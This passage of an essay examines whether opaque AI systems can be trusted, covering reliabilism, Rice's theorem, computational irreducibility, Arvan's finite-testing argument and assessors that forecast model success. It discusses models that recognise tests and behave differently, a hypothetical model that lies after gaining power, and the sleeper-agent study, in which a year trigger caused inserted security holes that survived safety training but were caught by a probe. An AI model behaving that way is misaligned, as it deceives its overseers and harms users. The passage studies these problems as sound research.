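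Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable: checks of the program against its mathematical model and of its results against measurements, agreement between quite different models, the track record of the techniques used, and the judgment of experts. As an example of agreement, they describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the population model put the share of people affected 5 to 10 per cent higher.

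Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask researchers for reasons to trust their methods of checking. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Their account suits the downloaded model in one respect, because the model the user tests is exactly the one the user will rely on. The account is weaker when conditions change. They hold that a reliable process will very probably be reliable again "in a similar situation", and accept that a method with a good record in one field may fail in a very different one. With a neural network, people often can't tell which situations are similar.

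In one of Ratti's two examples, a network that looks for cancer in medical images may rely on non-medical information that the images happen to contain. It could pass every test at one hospital and fail at another whose images lack that information. In the other example, someone can alter a few pixels so that the picture looks the same to a person but the network gets it wrong. A doctor who knew which features the network used could judge which changes matter. So not understanding how the network works does the most harm when conditions change.

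As a partial remedy, Doboszewski and Elder propose trusting opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. The analysis is also slow. An image published in 2019 used data from 2017, and one published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, and Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make it explainable if scientists compare its images with those from other algorithms.

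People can rely on a language model much more for code they can test than for advice nobody can check. Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because both may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts.

### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Some writers use mathematical logic to argue that program behaviour is unpredictable. Creel mentions the halting problem in a footnote as a sign that some outputs may be impossible to predict.

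The theorem is that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. The proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, starts from the assumption that such a program, *H*, exists. A programmer could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* would stop when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *P* would stop, and stops if *P* would run forever. When *D* gets its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

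In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

One example is the property of never printing a nerve gas recipe. For any program *P* and input *x*, we can write a new program that runs *P* on *x*, discards the result, and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe exactly when *P* stops on *x*. A checker that could always tell whether a program prints the recipe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no program could reliably contain a superintelligent AI, because it would have to determine whether running that AI would harm people.

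These theorems are about methods that must work for every program. They don't imply that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, a program that prints 7 and stops is easy to predict. The downloaded language model always stops, because each token takes a limited number of operations and the software limits the length of the answer. The number of possible prompts is also finite, so in principle someone could try them all and find out whether any produces the recipe.

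In practice, there are far too many prompts to try them all, and too many possible answers to list in a table. Some methods avoid trying every input, but they also have limits. Katz and colleagues showed that checking whether a neural network satisfies a given property for all inputs is NP-complete in general, so no known method is always fast. The amount of work varies from case to case, however, and they were able to prove properties of small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

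The theorems become more relevant if a model can write and run any program without limits on time or memory. Even then, developers don't need a method that works for every possible program. They can set limits, or build only systems whose important properties they can check.

### What is known about computational irreducibility

Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the outcome of some processes can't be found faster than by running them step by step. This idea fits the downloaded model better than the halting problem does because it applies to computations that stop, but it is much less firmly established.

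A complicated process may have a shortcut that is not obvious from looking at it. In the cellular automaton called Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous step. The resulting patterns look intricate, but a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends only on the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the starting row. The cell is black if exactly one of them was.

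Matthew Cook proved that another automaton, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given the right starting row, so no general method can answer every question about its unlimited future. Complexity theorists have also proved that some problems can't be solved much faster than a given time limit. These results show that some form of irreducibility exists.

Wolfram conjectures more broadly that nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated, which would make irreducibility very common. For Rule 30, one of his favourite examples, he offered a prize in 2019 for determining whether the computational effort needed to find the *n*th cell in the middle column must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

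No one has proved that a trained language model is irreducible, and there is evidence of partial shortcuts to computing its output. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them all together. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method made a large model two to three times as fast without changing the probabilities of its outputs. It saves time only because the small model often guesses correctly.

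Such guesses are very unlikely to match a long answer exactly, because they occasionally miss. But even if no shortcut predicts the exact wording, one may predict broader features, as Israeli and Goldenfeld found for some irreducible automata.

### Can finite testing show that a model is safe?

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can show a language model to be aligned, meaning that its behaviour reliably follows human values. His argument runs roughly as follows:

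1. A model can face an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can observe it in only a few of them.
2. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations. Some of them behave well in every test and badly in a situation that no test has covered.
3. So tests cannot establish that a model will behave well in new situations.
4. Studying the model's internal workings doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from a small subset of situations.

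Arvan compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. Both models fit all the same data until that moment. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. He concludes that people can make AI safe only through the kinds of police, military and social practices they use to reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour in each other.

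Steps 1 to 3 are correct if "establish" means "prove". But the same reasoning applies to everything people know from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, yet people reasonably expect the next one to be green.

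Arvan does have a reason to think the problem is worse for language models than for emeralds. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so their behaviour in tests may not be representative. This is a serious problem and the strongest part of his case, but it is an empirical claim about models and doesn't follow from the number of possible functions. That number also can't support his statement that people would "probably" discover misalignment only after it had caused harm, because infinitely many well-behaved functions fit the tests too, and comparing two infinite sets doesn't yield a probability.

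His example looks different for a downloaded model, whose weights define a single function that researchers have in full. The model has no clock, so its behaviour can't change on a certain date unless the date is in its input. Testers can enter any date they like, but creating a convincing imitation of power over humanity is much harder.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models with a hidden trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a follow-up, researchers at Anthropic trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the numbers inside such models as they processed a prompt, without giving it any examples of the bad behaviour or its trigger.

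The researchers measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.99. This counts against step 4, because internal evidence revealed what the model was about to do. But Hubinger's team built in the behavior deliberately, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

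Tests can also support statements about probability. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the model handles them all safely. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5 per cent (0.999^3,000). The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a service with 10 million requests a day would still have 10,000 failures a day. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of prompts that users haven't sent before. Testing can provide good evidence that a model doesn't fail often, but only weak evidence that it has no rare or deliberately hidden failures.

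Arvan's remedy, deterrence, faces the same difficulty. It works on an AI system only if people can predict how the system will react to the threat of punishment, and their evidence for that would also be finite.

### Forecasting success instead of words

Zhou and colleagues suggest forecasting only whether a system's result will be correct or safe, rather than everything it does. They call this research area Predictable AI. One approach is to train a second program, an assessor, on records of the first system's successes and failures. The assessor estimates the chance of success on a new task, often without running the first system.

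A system can be easy to understand even when its success is hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Anyone can predict its output, but predicting which complaints it will handle correctly requires knowing where each one belongs, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

In an early study with GPT-3 models, an assessor picked out data-cleaning tasks that the models had less than a 1 per cent chance of getting right. Rejecting those tasks avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, but obtaining it meant running the model each time.

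A more recent system, ADeLe, rates each question's demands on 18 scales, such as knowledge and quantitative reasoning. Its assessor uses these ratings to forecast whether a given model will answer correctly. The researchers tested it on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek and compared it with two other assessors. The table gives the average AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher forecast than one it gets wrong.

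| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| A numerical summary of its words | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| A language model trained to read the question | 0.840 | 0.788 |

The forecasts from the demand ratings were also well calibrated. On average, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 2 on new ones. Always forecasting a model's average score would also give good calibration, but it would not separate easy questions from hard ones. The AUROC shows that the assessor did separate them, although it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order on new tasks.

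People without such tools do much worse. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which ordinary users forecast when an AI would succeed. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was about 0.25, the same as always answering "50 per cent". A calibrated forecaster's score was 0.15. The users judged the AI as they would a person. They lost trust after it failed an easy question and trusted it too much after it solved a hard one.

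Human effort can still be a useful guide when researchers measure it. For software and cybersecurity tasks, an AI agent's chance of success falls in a regular way as the time that an expert would need increases. If *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is approximately

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *b* sets how steeply it falls. With *b* equal to 1, for example, the agent would complete a third of the tasks that take an expert twice as long as *h*. Someone can make this forecast without looking at a single weight.

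ADeLe's results also quantify the weak point in computational reliabilism. The assessor's AUROC fell from 0.839 to 0.810 on new kinds of task, so most of its skill carried over. But these tasks were benchmark questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old. An assessor must also be trained on past successes and failures, and nobody has such a record for the situation that worries Arvan most, in which a model holds real power over people.
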